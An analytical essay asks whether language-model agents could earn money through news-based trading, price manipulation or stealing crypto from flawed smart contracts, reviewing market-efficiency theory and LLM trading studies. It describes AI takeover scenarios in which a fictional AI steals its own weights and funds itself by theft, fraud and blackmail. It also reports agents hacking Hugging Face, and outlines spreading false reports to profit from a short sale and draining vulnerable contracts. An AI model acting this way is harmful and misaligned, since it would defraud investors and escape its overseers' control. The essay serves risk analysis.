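# Can AI systems make money in financial markets by trading, manipulation and crypto theft?

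## Why are financial markets a test of what a text-trained AI can do?

In financial markets, which are now mostly computer systems, people and firms trade shares, bonds, currencies and contracts based on them. Programs have done part of this trading for decades, following fixed rules or statistical models of past prices. In recent years developers have added large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions and write code. A language-model agent is a program in which such a model repeatedly chooses actions, such as trades or commands, and receives their results. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes a shift from automating single predictions to automating the whole process, from reading the news to placing the order. Gong expects most of these agents to work under human supervision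 in the near term.

Investors and regulators have obvious reasons to ask whether such agents could make money without supervision, honestly or dishonestly. The question also matters to a dispute about how dangerous AI systems can become.

### The missing world model

Some sceptics doubt that language models can be very dangerous because the models lack a world model, meaning an internal representation that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to one's own actions. In steps, the argument runs:

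1. To do serious harm on its own, an agent has to predict what its actions will lead to.
2. Predicting that takes a world model.
3. Models trained mainly on text do not have one.
4. So models trained mainly on text cannot do serious harm on their own.

The best-known defender of the third premise is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds world models. He restated the premise in Seoul on 12 October 2026, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, citing the Korea Herald. He said that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, yet any teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. In his view, next-word prediction works well for programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable, but most information in the real world is far harder to predict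 than language. He wants systems that learn physical laws and causes and can predict the effects of actions.

LeCun's own position on danger differs slightly from step 4. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. When Forlini (2026) asked him about it in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he answered that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. He blames the engineers and does not deny that the agents got in. Defending step 4 after that depends heavily on the words "on their own".

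### The reply

People who reply to this argument usually accept the first two premises but question how much of the world the model has to cover. Driving a car requires predicting friction, momentum and pedestrians, while emptying a badly protected online account requires predicting what some software will do and perhaps when the owner will notice. An informational model is a world model that covers text, code, prices and people's stated beliefs, but not physical objects and movement. If some dangerous actions require only an informational model, AI systems may be able to take them even if the comparison with the teenage driver is entirely correct.

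Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that an AI without a body could still do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Making money is one example, since a good deal of the world's money changes hands through messages between computers. Gong writes that markets have always rewarded "speed, scale, and quality in information processing".

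In remarks to Wired, reported in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, LeCun conceded that language models are "becoming really good at generating code", but said this would not lead to human-level intelligence. He also complained that the models have no lasting memory of their experience. This seems a smaller handicap for an AI trader than for a robot, because a program can save every position and past trade to a file and show the file to the model again.

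His argument also mixes two contrasts, one between language and the physical world, and one between what is predictable and what isn't. Driving a car is both physical and hard to predict, so it doesn't show which contrast matters. Finance is a more useful test because share prices and the code of financial programs are both non-physical, but prices are extremely hard to predict, while code does the same thing every time it runs under the same conditions. If text-trained models struggle because they don't understand physical things, they should cope with both. If they struggle because of unpredictability, they should do well against the code and badly against the price.

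### The sceptic's second line

A sceptic can accept the whole reply and still expect the agent to lose money, because the traders who set prices have read the same text and adapted, so prices already reflect what the agent learned. Suppose a model has learned from old articles that shares in companies with good results keep rising by 2% over the following week. Other traders have learned this too, so they buy within seconds of the announcement. The price rises by 2% at once, and an agent that buys afterwards gains nothing.

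The agent's trades also change the price. For each share, an exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell, called an order book. Suppose the best offer to buy is for 100 shares at $9.99, while sellers offer 100 shares at $10.01 and another 400 at $10.05. The two-cent gap between the best buying and selling prices is the bid-ask spread, and anyone who buys one share and immediately sells it loses that much. An agent that wants 300 shares immediately has to buy 100 at $10.01 and 200 at $10.05. It pays nearly $10.04 per share on average, and the cheapest share still on offer now costs $10.05. Other traders see this and may revise their opinion of the share, which is part of the two-way influence between beliefs and prices known as reflexivity.

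An agent can partly make up for stale training data by reading this morning's news and the current order book. But it still interprets the news with habits it picked up from older text, and it competes with others who have the same news. Gong writes that financial decisions are rarely one-shot predictions, and that a trader instead gathers information, interprets it, acts, watches what happens and acts again.

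Most professional fund managers fail to beat the market after fees, but that doesn't mean they lack a model of the world. An AI's failure to forecast prices is therefore weak evidence about what it lacks. Lasting success would be stronger evidence of its abilities, if luck and hindsight could be ruled out.

### Why money matters in accounts of AI risk

Money is useful for almost any goal, so an AI with almost any goal would have some reason to acquire it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that most final goals would lead an agent to seek resources. He also lists six abilities that would give a machine a strategic advantage if it had them to a superhuman degree. Two of these are hacking, which it could use to steal funds, and economic productivity, which it could use to earn wealth to spend on influence, services and hardware.

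*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells a story about an AI named Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer and needs somewhere to run it. It gets the use of 2,000 GPUs, the chips that run such models, through some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverting computing capacity from existing server farms. Later copies run scams and do remote freelance work, using AI-generated video for the job interviews. Sable also bribes researchers and funds questionable laboratories abroad. In the guide's account, none of Sable's income comes from trading.

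The book presents the ending of its story as a prediction and the details as illustrations. On the book's website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* describes the aim as "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario", which suggests that the authors think a real system could need fewer steps. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that the hacked crypto wallets are unnecessary drama. He finds it more believable that people would gradually hand an AI control of the economy because it makes economic sense.

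If Alexander is right, an AI might never have to steal its first million dollars. The ability to do so would still matter for systems that nobody has decided to fund, such as a stolen copy, and for systems that accumulate money without their owners' knowledge. In these cases human supervision has already failed, so it seems worth knowing how hard the theft would be.

### Forecasting prices

An agent can make money in a market legitimately by predicting prices better than other people do. It can buy a share if it expects the price to rise, or sell short if it expects a fall, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. If it sells the share for $10 and buys it back at $8, it keeps $2, minus a fee for the loan. If the price rises to $15 instead, it loses $5 plus the fee. The potential loss is unlimited because there is no limit to how high the price can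 rise.

To do this well, the agent has to know more than whether news is good. A company's shares can drop on the day it reports 20% profit growth if buyers had been counting on 30%. The agent needs an estimate of what everyone else already expects and a reason to think they are wrong. It competes with every other trader in that share, including firms with faster computers and better data, and it pays the spread on each trade.

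Leverage, which means trading with borrowed money, can turn small advantages into large sums. With $100 of its own and $900 borrowed, an agent can hold $1,000 of shares. A 5% rise then earns $50, half its stake, but a 10% fall loses the whole stake.

A profit alone is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because nearly everyone makes one in a good year. Analysts therefore separate beta, the return that comes from exposure to the market as a whole, from alpha, the return left after subtracting beta and whatever known investment styles would have earned. Suppose the market rises 10% and a fund holds shares that tend to move 1.2 times as much as the market. If the fund returns 15%, 12 points are beta and the other 3 are alpha, unless they came from a known style, such as favouring small companies in a year when small companies did well.

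The Sharpe ratio measures return adjusted for risk. It is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of that return (how widely it swings around its average). A fund that averages 10% a year while safe government bills pay 4%, with a volatility of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 6/12, or 0.5. If it doubles its position with money borrowed at 4%, its average return rises to 16%, but its volatility doubles to 24%, so the ratio is still 0.5. Because borrowing more increases a trader's profits but not the ratio, the ratio is useful for comparing an AI with a human or a plain index fund.

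### Manipulating prices

A manipulator moves the price. An agent could sell 1,000 shares short at $10, spread a false report that the company forged its accounts, and buy the shares back at $9, gaining $1,000 before costs. It seems to need some idea of what other traders read, which claims they will believe, and how quickly they will sell, but it needs to know almost nothing about the company.

Manipulation looks better suited than forecasting to a model trained on text, since so much of what people write is about beliefs and persuasion. But other traders have their own money at stake and learn to distrust a source that has fooled them before. Exchanges also watch for suspicious patterns of orders, and regulators can fine or prosecute whoever is behind them. Traders who only forecast well don't face these penalties, because they are breaking no law.

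### Exploiting faulty financial software

In the Bloomberg column *AI Can Steal Crypto Now*, Levine (2025) imagines the owners of a superintelligent machine asking it how to make money. He jokes that the proper science-fiction answer is "steal everyone's crypto", though the idea has a technical basis.

Crypto assets live on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies and extend by common rules, without a bank. When Ana sends Ben one coin, she signs the transfer with a secret key, the computers check the signature, and soon every copy shows the coin as Ben's. Neither of them has to show a passport. Marino and Juels (2025) point out in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* that anyone can have a blockchain address with just a pair of cryptographic keys, and that one person can hold many addresses. A program can generate these keys as easily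 as a person can. The blockchain's openness also works against thieves, because everyone can see the amount of every transaction and the addresses on both sides.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves assets according to its own rules. For example, Ana might put 100 coins into one that releases them to Ben on 1 March, without a banker or lawyer to carry out the instruction. If the programmer forgot to make the contract check who is requesting the coins, a stranger can claim them on 1 March before Ben does.

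A thief may not want to keep the tokens taken from the contract, since many crypto tokens rise and fall sharply in price. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. A thief who exchanges the stolen tokens for 1,000 stablecoins worth a dollar each should still have about $1,000 the next day, even if the stolen tokens halve in price.

For this kind of theft, the agent must know what the contract's code does, including in cases its programmer never considered, and what assets the contract currently holds. It can often read both on the blockchain and rehearse the attack on a private copy. This is close to the work LeCun says language models excel at. The staleness objection is also weaker here, because a flaw doesn't fade as more people learn of it, as a pattern in share prices does. It remains until the developers fix the contract or someone else empties it.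 The agent's opponents are therefore mainly the people who audit and maintain the code, rival thieves who may get there first, and, after the theft, anyone who tries to trace the money.

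## Why should markets defeat knowledge learned from text?

The efficient-market hypothesis is the idea that prices already reflect whatever a reader could learn. Its best-known advocate, Eugene Fama of the University of Chicago, defined an efficient market in 1970 as one whose prices always fully reflect the available information.

Fama distinguished three forms of the efficient market hypothesis. In the weak form, prices reflect all the information in past prices. In the semi-strong form, they reflect all public information, including company accounts and newspapers, and in the strong form they reflect private information too. The semi-strong form matters most here because language models train mostly on public text. If it holds, an agent that has read every annual report and trading manual should still earn, on average, only the ordinary return for the risk it takes.

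### Why some reward has to remain

If studying companies never paid, nobody would spend money on it, and then it's unclear how the information would get into prices. The economists Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), turned this puzzle into a model. In their model, traders can buy a risky asset whose payoff has two parts. Anyone can learn the first part by paying for research, and nobody can know the second in advance. Traders who pay for research buy more when the result is good, which raises the price. The others see only the price, but they know from experience how prices and payoffs tend to go together. The paradox then runs as follows:

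1. Suppose some traders pay for research and nothing else moves the price. Everyone can then work out the research result from the price.
2. Each paying trader realises that they could stop paying and read the price like everyone else, so they all stop.
3. Now the price contains no information about the payoff.
4. A single trader who pays for research would know more than everyone else and could profit, as long as the research isn't too expensive. So someone pays, and we are back at step 1.

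Grossman and Stiglitz resolve the circularity by adding noise. The supply of the asset varies for reasons that other traders can't see, such as a large owner selling shares to pay a tax bill. A high price may then mean either that research found good news or that sellers are temporarily scarce. The price reveals only part of what the researchers know, so they keep some advantage. As more traders pay for research, the price reveals more and the advantage shrinks, until paying for research and not paying are equally attractive.

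For one case, with normally distributed payoffs and traders who all dislike risk equally, they solve the model exactly. The share of the research result that the price fails to reveal is:

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the price and the research result, *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, *c* is the cost of the research, and *n* is the variance of the knowable part of the payoff divided by the variance of the unknowable part. If *ac* is 0.05 and *n* is 1, about 10.5% of the variation in the research result can't be inferred from the price. Halving the cost reduces this to about 5%. The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula because extra noise makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it, and their trading exactly offsets the effect of the noise on how much can be inferred from the price.

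Grossman and Stiglitz say they want to "redefine the Efficient Markets notion, not destroy it". In their account, the reward for being informed roughly covers the cost of becoming informed. An agent whose knowledge comes from widely read books should therefore expect little profit from it, since its rivals can get the same knowledge for almost nothing. Language models also make a lot of research cheaper, but they do so for everyone who has one, so an agent profits from cheap research only while most of its competitors are still paying more.

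### How traders use up a signal

Suppose a share costs $10.00, and an article implies it will be worth $10.20 next week. Each trader who acts on the article buys 1,000 shares, which raises the price by one cent. Each also pays four cents per share in spread and fees. If they buy one after another, the *n*th trader gains 20 − *n* − 4 cents per share.

| Trader | Price paid | Gain per share before costs | Gain per share after costs |
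|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $10.01 | 19 cents | 15 cents |
| 6th | $10.06 | 14 cents | 10 cents |
| 11th | $10.11 | 9 cents | 5 cents |
| 16th | $10.16 | 4 cents | 0 |
| 17th | $10.17 | 3 cents | −1 cent |

The first trader makes $150 and the sixteenth makes nothing, so buying stops at $10.16. All of them are right about the share, but the early ones make most of the money. Someone who studies the records later will find that shares still rise by about four cents after articles like this one. That prediction is correct, but anyone who pays four cents a share to trade on it makes no profit.

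Now suppose each trader also has to spend $50, or five cents per share, on research to interpret the article. Buying then stops with the eleventh trader, at $10.11, which is nine cents below the share's value. Four of those cents cover trading costs, and the other five are what Grossman and Stiglitz say must remain to pay for research.

### When beliefs change what the share is worth

In that example the share would be worth $10.20 next week whatever the traders did. George Soros, who made a fortune as a hedge fund manager, thinks markets often don't work like this. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, Soros (2014) says people think both to understand the world, which he calls the cognitive function, and to change it to their advantage, which he calls the manipulative function. Both functions operate at once in a market, creating a feedback loop he calls reflexivity.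 Traders' beliefs affect prices, prices affect companies and borrowers, and the results affect what traders believe next.

One of his examples is a company that issues shares at an inflated price. The investors' enthusiasm produces part of the growth that seems to justify it. Suppose the company has 100 shares and earns $100 a year, or $1 per share. Investors will pay $40 per share, so it sells 100 new shares and puts the $4,000 into projects that earn 5%, or $200 a year. It now earns $300 on 200 shares, or $1.50 per share. If investors had paid only $10, the same sale would have raised $1,000 and added $50 of profit, and earnings would have fallen to 75 cents per share.

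In what Soros calls positive feedback, beliefs and events push each other further in the same direction. His simplest case is a property boom. Easy credit raises house prices, higher prices make borrowers look safer, and lenders relax their standards and lend more. Eventually people notice that their expectations are far from reality, and the loop runs in reverse, usually faster, because indebted owners have to sell. With negative feedback, traders correct their mistakes and prices settle down. Soros regards the efficient market as a rare, extreme case of negative feedback.

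If he is right, prices can be badly wrong for years, but recognising a bubble isn't enough for an AI to profit from it. An agent that sells short at $10 because it thinks the share is worth $5 will lose its stake if the price first goes to $20. Soros himself doesn't expect theories of markets to yield determinate predictions. He says his framework helped him anticipate the 2008 financial crisis, though one successful investor's account of his own success can't rule out luck. He also leaves open whether a computerised trading program counts as a "thinking participant", but this hardly matters for the feedback loop, since the program's orders move prices like anyone else's.

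Soros names John Maynard Keynes as a forerunner. In 1936 Keynes compared financial markets to a beauty contest in which participants have to guess the most popular choice. Contestants should ignore their own taste and pick the face they think the others will pick, and the others are reasoning the same way. Similarly, a trader may pay $10 for a share they consider worth $8 if they expect someone to pay $12 for it next month. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what investors like, but investors' expectations of each other may have changed since that text was written.

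### Anti-inductive markets

Induction means expecting a pattern to continue because it has held so far. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, argues that this habit works nearly everywhere except in markets. Suppose a coin with an unknown bias comes up heads nine times in a row. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another head at 10/11. Yudkowsky writes that in finance, if everyone else saw the same nine flips, the odds are probably back to fifty-fifty. His example is the Dow Jones share index, which tended to fall on Fridays and rise on Mondays until people published the pattern and it went away.

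A commenter called behemoth objected that beliefs about a coin don't change the coin, and pointed out that events can be predictable when prices are not. Yudkowsky added a note explaining that the example was a humorous exaggeration. A more accurate version of his point uses a contract that pays $1 if a particular later flip comes up heads. After nine heads, the contract should cost 10/11 of a dollar, or about 90.9 cents. If the next flip is heads, the price rises to 11/12, about 91.7 cents, and if it is tails, the price falls to 10/12, about 83.3 cents. Weighted by their chances, these two prices average exactly the current price, so buying the contract earns nothing on average, even though the coin is still highly predictable.

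Yudkowsky goes further, writing, "Whatever is believed in, stops being real." Another commenter, dankane, pointed out that some patterns last even when everyone knows about them, because traders can't profit by acting on them. For example, two shares of the same company always have closely related prices. In at least one well-documented case, traders' use of a theory even made it more accurate for a while.

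### Models that change the market

A call option is the right to buy a share at a set price up to a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost, building partly on work by Robert C. Merton. One input is the share's volatility, since an option gains from a large rise and its owner can let it lapse after a fall. Traders can also use the formula to work out, from an option's market price, the volatility that would justify it. If the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same end date should give the same volatility.

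The sociologist MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and Its Worlds*, reports that prices on the Chicago options exchange, which opened in 1973, initially fitted the Black-Scholes formula worse than prices in the older, informal New York market. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences between market prices and the formula's prices were too small to matter economically. One reason was that traders used sheets of theoretical prices that Black sold them. The traders looked for two options on the same share where one was too expensive relative to the other, then sold the expensive one and bought the cheap one. These trades pushed the first price down and the second up, moving both towards the formula's prices.

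The formula also assumed that trading costs nothing and that anyone can borrow freely at the lowest interest rate. MacKenzie calls these assumptions wildly unrealistic for 1973, but they became more realistic, partly because the theory made options trading respectable and helped the exchange grow. MacKenzie (2006), *An Engine, Not a Camera*, uses the word "performativity" for economics that becomes part of the economy it describes.

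The fit broke down with the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6% in a day. Many large investors had bought portfolio insurance, a technique based on the option formula that required them to sell more and more index futures (contracts that track a share index) as prices fell. According to an article on Today in the Markets, this was sensible when a few investors did it but dangerous when many did, and it probably made the crash worse. The article adds that when the economist Mark Rubinstein repeated his earlier tests after the crash, option prices no longer followed the formula. Options that protect against large falls had become more expensive than the formula implied.

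MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, use the 1987 crash as their main example of how trading on a model can undermine the model's assumptions. How much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash remains uncertain. Still, a program trained on option prices up to 1986 would have learned a rule that was accurate at the time, and after 1987 it would have sold crash protection too cheaply.

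Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the adaptive markets hypothesis in 2004 to allow for such changes. He compares groups of traders to species that compete for food. When many traders chase few opportunities, prices become efficient. When losses drive some traders out, or conditions change, old opportunities can come back. An agent in such a market has to keep learning, because what a strategy earns depends on who else is using it. The hypothesis is hard to refute, though, since it can explain both why a strategy stops working (more rivals) and why it works again later (fewer rivals). To be useful, it needs a measure of how quickly traders adapt.

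### What happened to published patterns

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) measured how well 97 characteristics, such as a company's size or its share's recent performance, predicted share returns before and after academic studies published them. The characteristics came from 80 studies and relied on public data. For most of them, McLean and Pontiff built a portfolio that buys the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and sells short the fifth with the worst. They then compared each portfolio's returns over three periods: the years the original study covered, the gap between the end of its data and publication, and the years after publication, up to 2013.

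The estimated equation is R = α + β₁ × (after the sample, before publication) + β₂ × (after publication) + error. R is a portfolio's monthly return, α is the portfolio's average return during the original study, and each bracket equals 1 in its period and 0 otherwise. Because each portfolio has its own α, the method compares each pattern with its own past.

Returns averaged 0.582% a month in the original periods. They were 0.150 percentage points (26%) lower in the gap before publication and 0.337 points (58%) lower after publication. A trader who bought $10,000 of shares and sold another $10,000 short would have made about $58 a month in the original periods, $43 in the gap and $24.50 after publication, before trading costs.

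The first fall, of 26%, could come from chance, because researchers try many patterns and some fit the old data by accident. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the upper limit for this effect, because some traders probably learned of the patterns before publication. That leaves at least 32 percentage points for traders who acted on the published research. If the returns instead compensated investors for risk, publication shouldn't reduce them, since investors would still demand the same compensation. After publication, trading in the affected shares also increased, as did short selling of the shares predicted to do badly, which is consistent with people acting on the papers.

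Investors learned slowly. Returns changed little during the first two years after publication and fell further in the third and fourth, although these yearly estimates are imprecise. The data rule out a complete disappearance of the patterns as clearly as they rule out publication having no effect. Returns held up better in portfolios of shares that are costly or risky to trade. These remaining returns resemble the four cents that nobody could collect in the example above.

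Strategies from newer papers seem to lose more of their performance after publication. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that the drop in a strategy's Sharpe ratio after publication grows by five percentage points with each later year of publication. That could mean that more money is now invested in each newly published strategy, or that later researchers fitted more patterns to noise. Either way, an agent that copied its strategies from the latest papers should expect worse results than those papers report. This evidence supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. After publication, less than half of the reported return was left, and trading costs would have taken some of that, but a diligent reader with low costs could still have had an edge for several years.

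### Knowledge that competition may not destroy

The argument is strongest for public knowledge about prices that other traders have had time to use. The price may not yet reflect a public article that appeared a minute ago if few people have acted on it. The first trader in the table still earned 15 cents per share. A language model could earn that too if it interprets news faster or better than its rivals, but only tests on actual news can show whether it does. Its advantage would shrink as rivals installed similar models. In the model of Grossman and Stiglitz, trading nearly stops when almost everyone is informed, because people who hold the same beliefs have little reason to trade.

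The argument is weaker for private information. Someone who knows of a takeover before it is announced can profit whatever other traders have read, although in most countries it's a crime for company insiders to do so. Traders can also legally profit from public facts that take a lot of work to collect, such as details scattered across ten thousand company filings. The patterns that McLean and Pontiff studied were in public data for decades before anyone published them. A fact's value to a trader depends on how many others have already found and used it, and an AI agent that can read large amounts of text at low cost might find some that people have missed.

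Errors in a smart contract's code don't fade as people learn of them. Soros's contrast between reflexive statements and "It is raining", which is true or false whatever people believe, helps to explain why. A flaw that lets a stranger withdraw money also exists whatever people believe. If sixteen people discover such a flaw in a contract that holds $10,000, the flaw is still worth $10,000 to whoever acts first, but sixteen traders were enough to use up the signal in the article.

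The anti-inductive effect still partly applies to smart contracts. Developers and thieves check for well-known kinds of flaw first, so a contract that still holds a lot of money has probably passed those checks. An agent therefore has to find a flaw that others overlooked, but it can test that flaw against the code without guessing what anyone else believes.

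## Can language models predict stock returns from news?

A trader can profit from a news article by acting on it before the stock's price reflects the news. Whether a language model can do this depends on how well it interprets the news and how slowly other traders react. Economists test this by having a model score headlines and then simulating trades based on the scores.

### From headline to trade

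The best-known test comes from Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* In their latest revision, of October 2025, it works as follows:

1. A prompt tells GPT-4 to act as a financial expert and asks whether a headline is good or bad for a named company's share price in the short term. The model sees only the headline.
2. GPT-4 answers yes, no or unknown, which becomes a score of 1, −1 or 0.
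3. If a company has several headlines on one day, the researchers combine their scores.
4. A simulated portfolio buys equal amounts of every share with a positive score and sells short equal amounts of every share with a negative one. For overnight news, it trades when the market opens and closes its positions at the end of that day.

Holding both long and short positions cancels out most of the effect of the market's overall movement. Suppose a trader buys $100 of one share and shorts $100 of another, and the whole market drops. If the first share falls 1% and the second falls 3%, the trader loses $1 on the first and gains $3 on the second.

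A December 2023 headline reported that the insurer Cigna had given up its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned to buy back its own shares. A commercial sentiment score rated this as good news for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders might lose the premium that a buyer would have paid. Rating the headline correctly requires knowing who gains from a takeover, which counting positive words doesn't reveal.

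### Earlier attempts

For a long time, researchers mostly counted words. In *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (2007), Paul Tetlock measured the pessimism of a Wall Street Journal column from its words. He found that unusually pessimistic columns tended to precede market falls that later reversed. Tetlock, Saar-Tsechansky and Macskassy then studied news stories about individual large American companies from 1980 to 2004. According to LeCompte, in *Financial News Sentiment Predicts Stock Returns?*, trading on the tone of these stories would have earned 21.1% a year before trading costs and nothing after them.

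A fixed list of negative words may not contain the words that matter to investors. *Predicting Returns With Text Data* (Ke, Kelly and Xiu, 2019) instead uses share returns to choose the words. Its method finds terms that tend to appear alongside rising or falling prices, gives each term a weight, and combines the weights into a score for the article.

Chen, Kelly and Xiu replaced word lists with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An ordinary regression can then estimate which kinds of text tend to precede high returns. Their study covers 16 stock markets and news in 13 languages (Li 2024, *Discussion*). According to *The Inefficient Pricing of News* (Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), they found that prices take up to a few days to absorb news and that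 sophisticated investors could make a small profit from the delay after costs.

Lopez-Lira and Tang's approach is simpler, since GPT-4 needs no return data at all and anyone with a ChatGPT account could copy it.

### What GPT-4 could predict

Lopez-Lira and Tang tested a version of GPT-4 whose training data end in September 2021 on headlines from October 2021 to May 2024. The dates matter because a model that has already read what happened next can seem to predict it, an error called look-ahead bias. The sample has 159,137 observations (a headline matched to a company and a date) on 4,123 American companies. About two thirds are press releases. The sample excludes repeated news and headlines that only report a share's rise or fall.

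Each return has two parts, the initial reaction and the drift. For overnight news, the initial reaction is the price change from the previous close to the next open, and the drift is the change from that open to the close later that day. Someone who reads the headline and then trades can earn only the drift.

GPT-4's scores matched the initial reaction very well. Shares whose news it scored as good opened 1.27% higher on average, and those whose news it scored as bad opened 1.79% lower. If it had been possible to trade on the scores before the news came out, the portfolio would have gained on 93% of days. A typical day's portfolio held about 95 shares, so individual mistakes mostly averaged out, and the 93% doesn't measure how often GPT-4 was right about a headline.

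The drift was much smaller. The portfolio gained 0.34% a day before costs and rose on 58% of days. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.97, which is extremely high. Returns continued at 0.19% on the second day and then faded until they were undetectable.

The older models GPT-1, GPT-2 and BERT, an early Google model, all had negative Sharpe ratios, while GPT-3.5 reached 1.66. Larger models didn't always do better. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters reached only 0.97, less than the 1.26 of DistilBART-MNLI, a far smaller model. Lopez-Lira and Tang also trained a regression on OpenAI embeddings, which came close to GPT-4 on overnight news (2.53) but fell further behind on daytime news (1.71 against 2.63), where it had about a quarter as much data.

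### Costs, small companies and bad news

The strategy replaces nearly all its holdings every day. With $100 in long positions and $100 in short positions, it makes about $190 of round trips a day, each consisting of one purchase and one sale of the same share. It earns an average of 34 cents a day before trading costs. At 20 basis points per round trip, those costs are 38 cents a day, so the strategy loses money. It would break even at about 18 basis points per round trip.

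| Cost per round trip | Total return, October 2021 to May 2024 | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 700% | 2.97 |
| 5 basis points | over 300% | 2.13 |
| 10 basis points | over 100% | 1.29 |
| 20 basis points | a loss | −0.39 |

Trading less helps only a little. If the portfolio moves a quarter of the way towards its new target each day, its Sharpe ratio at a cost of 10 basis points rises from 1.29 to 1.34, but it holds much smaller positions and earns less. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the pattern.

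About three quarters of the daily gain, 26 of the 34 basis points, came from shorting companies with bad news. When Lopez-Lira and Tang divided companies into three groups by size, the smallest fell 2.33% at first on bad news and another 0.70% during the day. The largest fell 1.12% and then recovered 0.06%, so shorting them after the market opened lost money. If the portfolio weights companies by market value, which puts most of the money into large companies, the Sharpe ratio before trading costs drops from 2.97 to 0.56. Costs of five basis points are enough to make it negative.

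Small companies' shares are the hardest to trade because they have fewer buyers and sellers, and a short seller has to find someone willing to lend them. Those obstacles probably explain why the drift persisted. But it isn't confined to the smallest companies. The strategy still returned over 300% before costs when it excluded them and shares priced at $5 or less.

### Reading the news without seeing the future

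If the result is sound, prices are slow to reflect some public text. GPT-4 was interpreting reports of past events, not forecasting new ones. It correctly judged what the reports meant for a company's share price, and some investors took another day or two to reach the same view.

How well GPT-4 predicted later price movements depended on the type of news. After earnings reports and clinical trial results, its scores matched the initial reaction but did not predict any further movement. Many investors watch for these announcements and know how to read them. After reports of company insiders trading their own shares, prices kept drifting in the direction GPT-4 indicated, by an average of 26 basis points. These reports are harder to interpret, because an executive may be selling shares out of pessimism about the company or just to pay for a house.

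A program that takes a few seconds to answer also seems fast enough to trade on the drift. When news came out during trading hours, GPT-4's scores did not significantly predict returns between the first and the fifteenth minute, but they did predict returns from the fifteenth minute until the market closed.

Language models do worse when they forecast from past prices alone. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, showed models the past returns of individual shares and asked for short-term forecasts. The forecasts extrapolated past trends too strongly, although such short-term returns tend to reverse. They were also too optimistic on average, and their ranges for possible returns were too narrow.

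GPT-4's agreement with the market's initial reactions is the more telling result for the dispute about world models. GPT-4 seems to have learned from text how investors respond to events, which is part of what an informational model has to contain. But most of the response was over before anyone could trade on it.

### Has the edge gone?

The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang think the spread of language models may have caused the decline. In their theoretical model, the signal weakens as more traders adopt good language models.

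They call the evidence suggestive, and it's weaker than the steady decline makes it look. A Sharpe ratio from three months of daily returns has a margin of error of about four points either way, and one from five months about three. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so its users can't have caused most of the fall between 2021 and 2022. The later fall fits that explanation better. It also fits what McLean and Pontiff found about published patterns, since the first version of the paper appeared in April 2023 and attracted wide attention.

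Lopez-Lira said in i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage* that the basic strategy had probably already stopped working, though it might do better in less efficient markets. According to the interview, the strategy remained profitable after costs of 25 basis points, but the latest version of the paper no longer supports that claim.

Other researchers have found similar predictability with different methods. Zarattini and Barbon (2025) start from momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. They ask ChatGPT whether recent news supports the trend continuing, and use the answers to decide which large American companies to buy and how much of each. This improved the Sharpe ratio even after the model's training cutoff. According to CXO Advisory, that part of the test ran from January 2024 to March 2025 and assumed trading costs of only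 two basis points. The period is short, but the result is some evidence that news scores can still help with large companies if the strategy trades less often.

*ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) applies the idea to the market as a whole. Trading on forecasts based on how much good news ChatGPT identified gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, compared with 0.30 for holding the market. That improvement is useful to an investor, but the ratio is far below 2.97.

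Didisheim and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the edge from trading on news is not vanishing. They computed embeddings for 6.7 million Reuters articles from 1996 to 2022. Using 132 company characteristics, such as size and profitability, they predicted what each company's news would be about and subtracted the prediction from the embeddings, leaving what they call pure news. A portfolio that traded on pure news once a month had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1, compared with 1.1 for the unadjusted embeddings. The adjustment reduced the average return from 5.3% to 4.8%, but it cut volatility by 70% by removing risks that the news signals shared with known investment styles.

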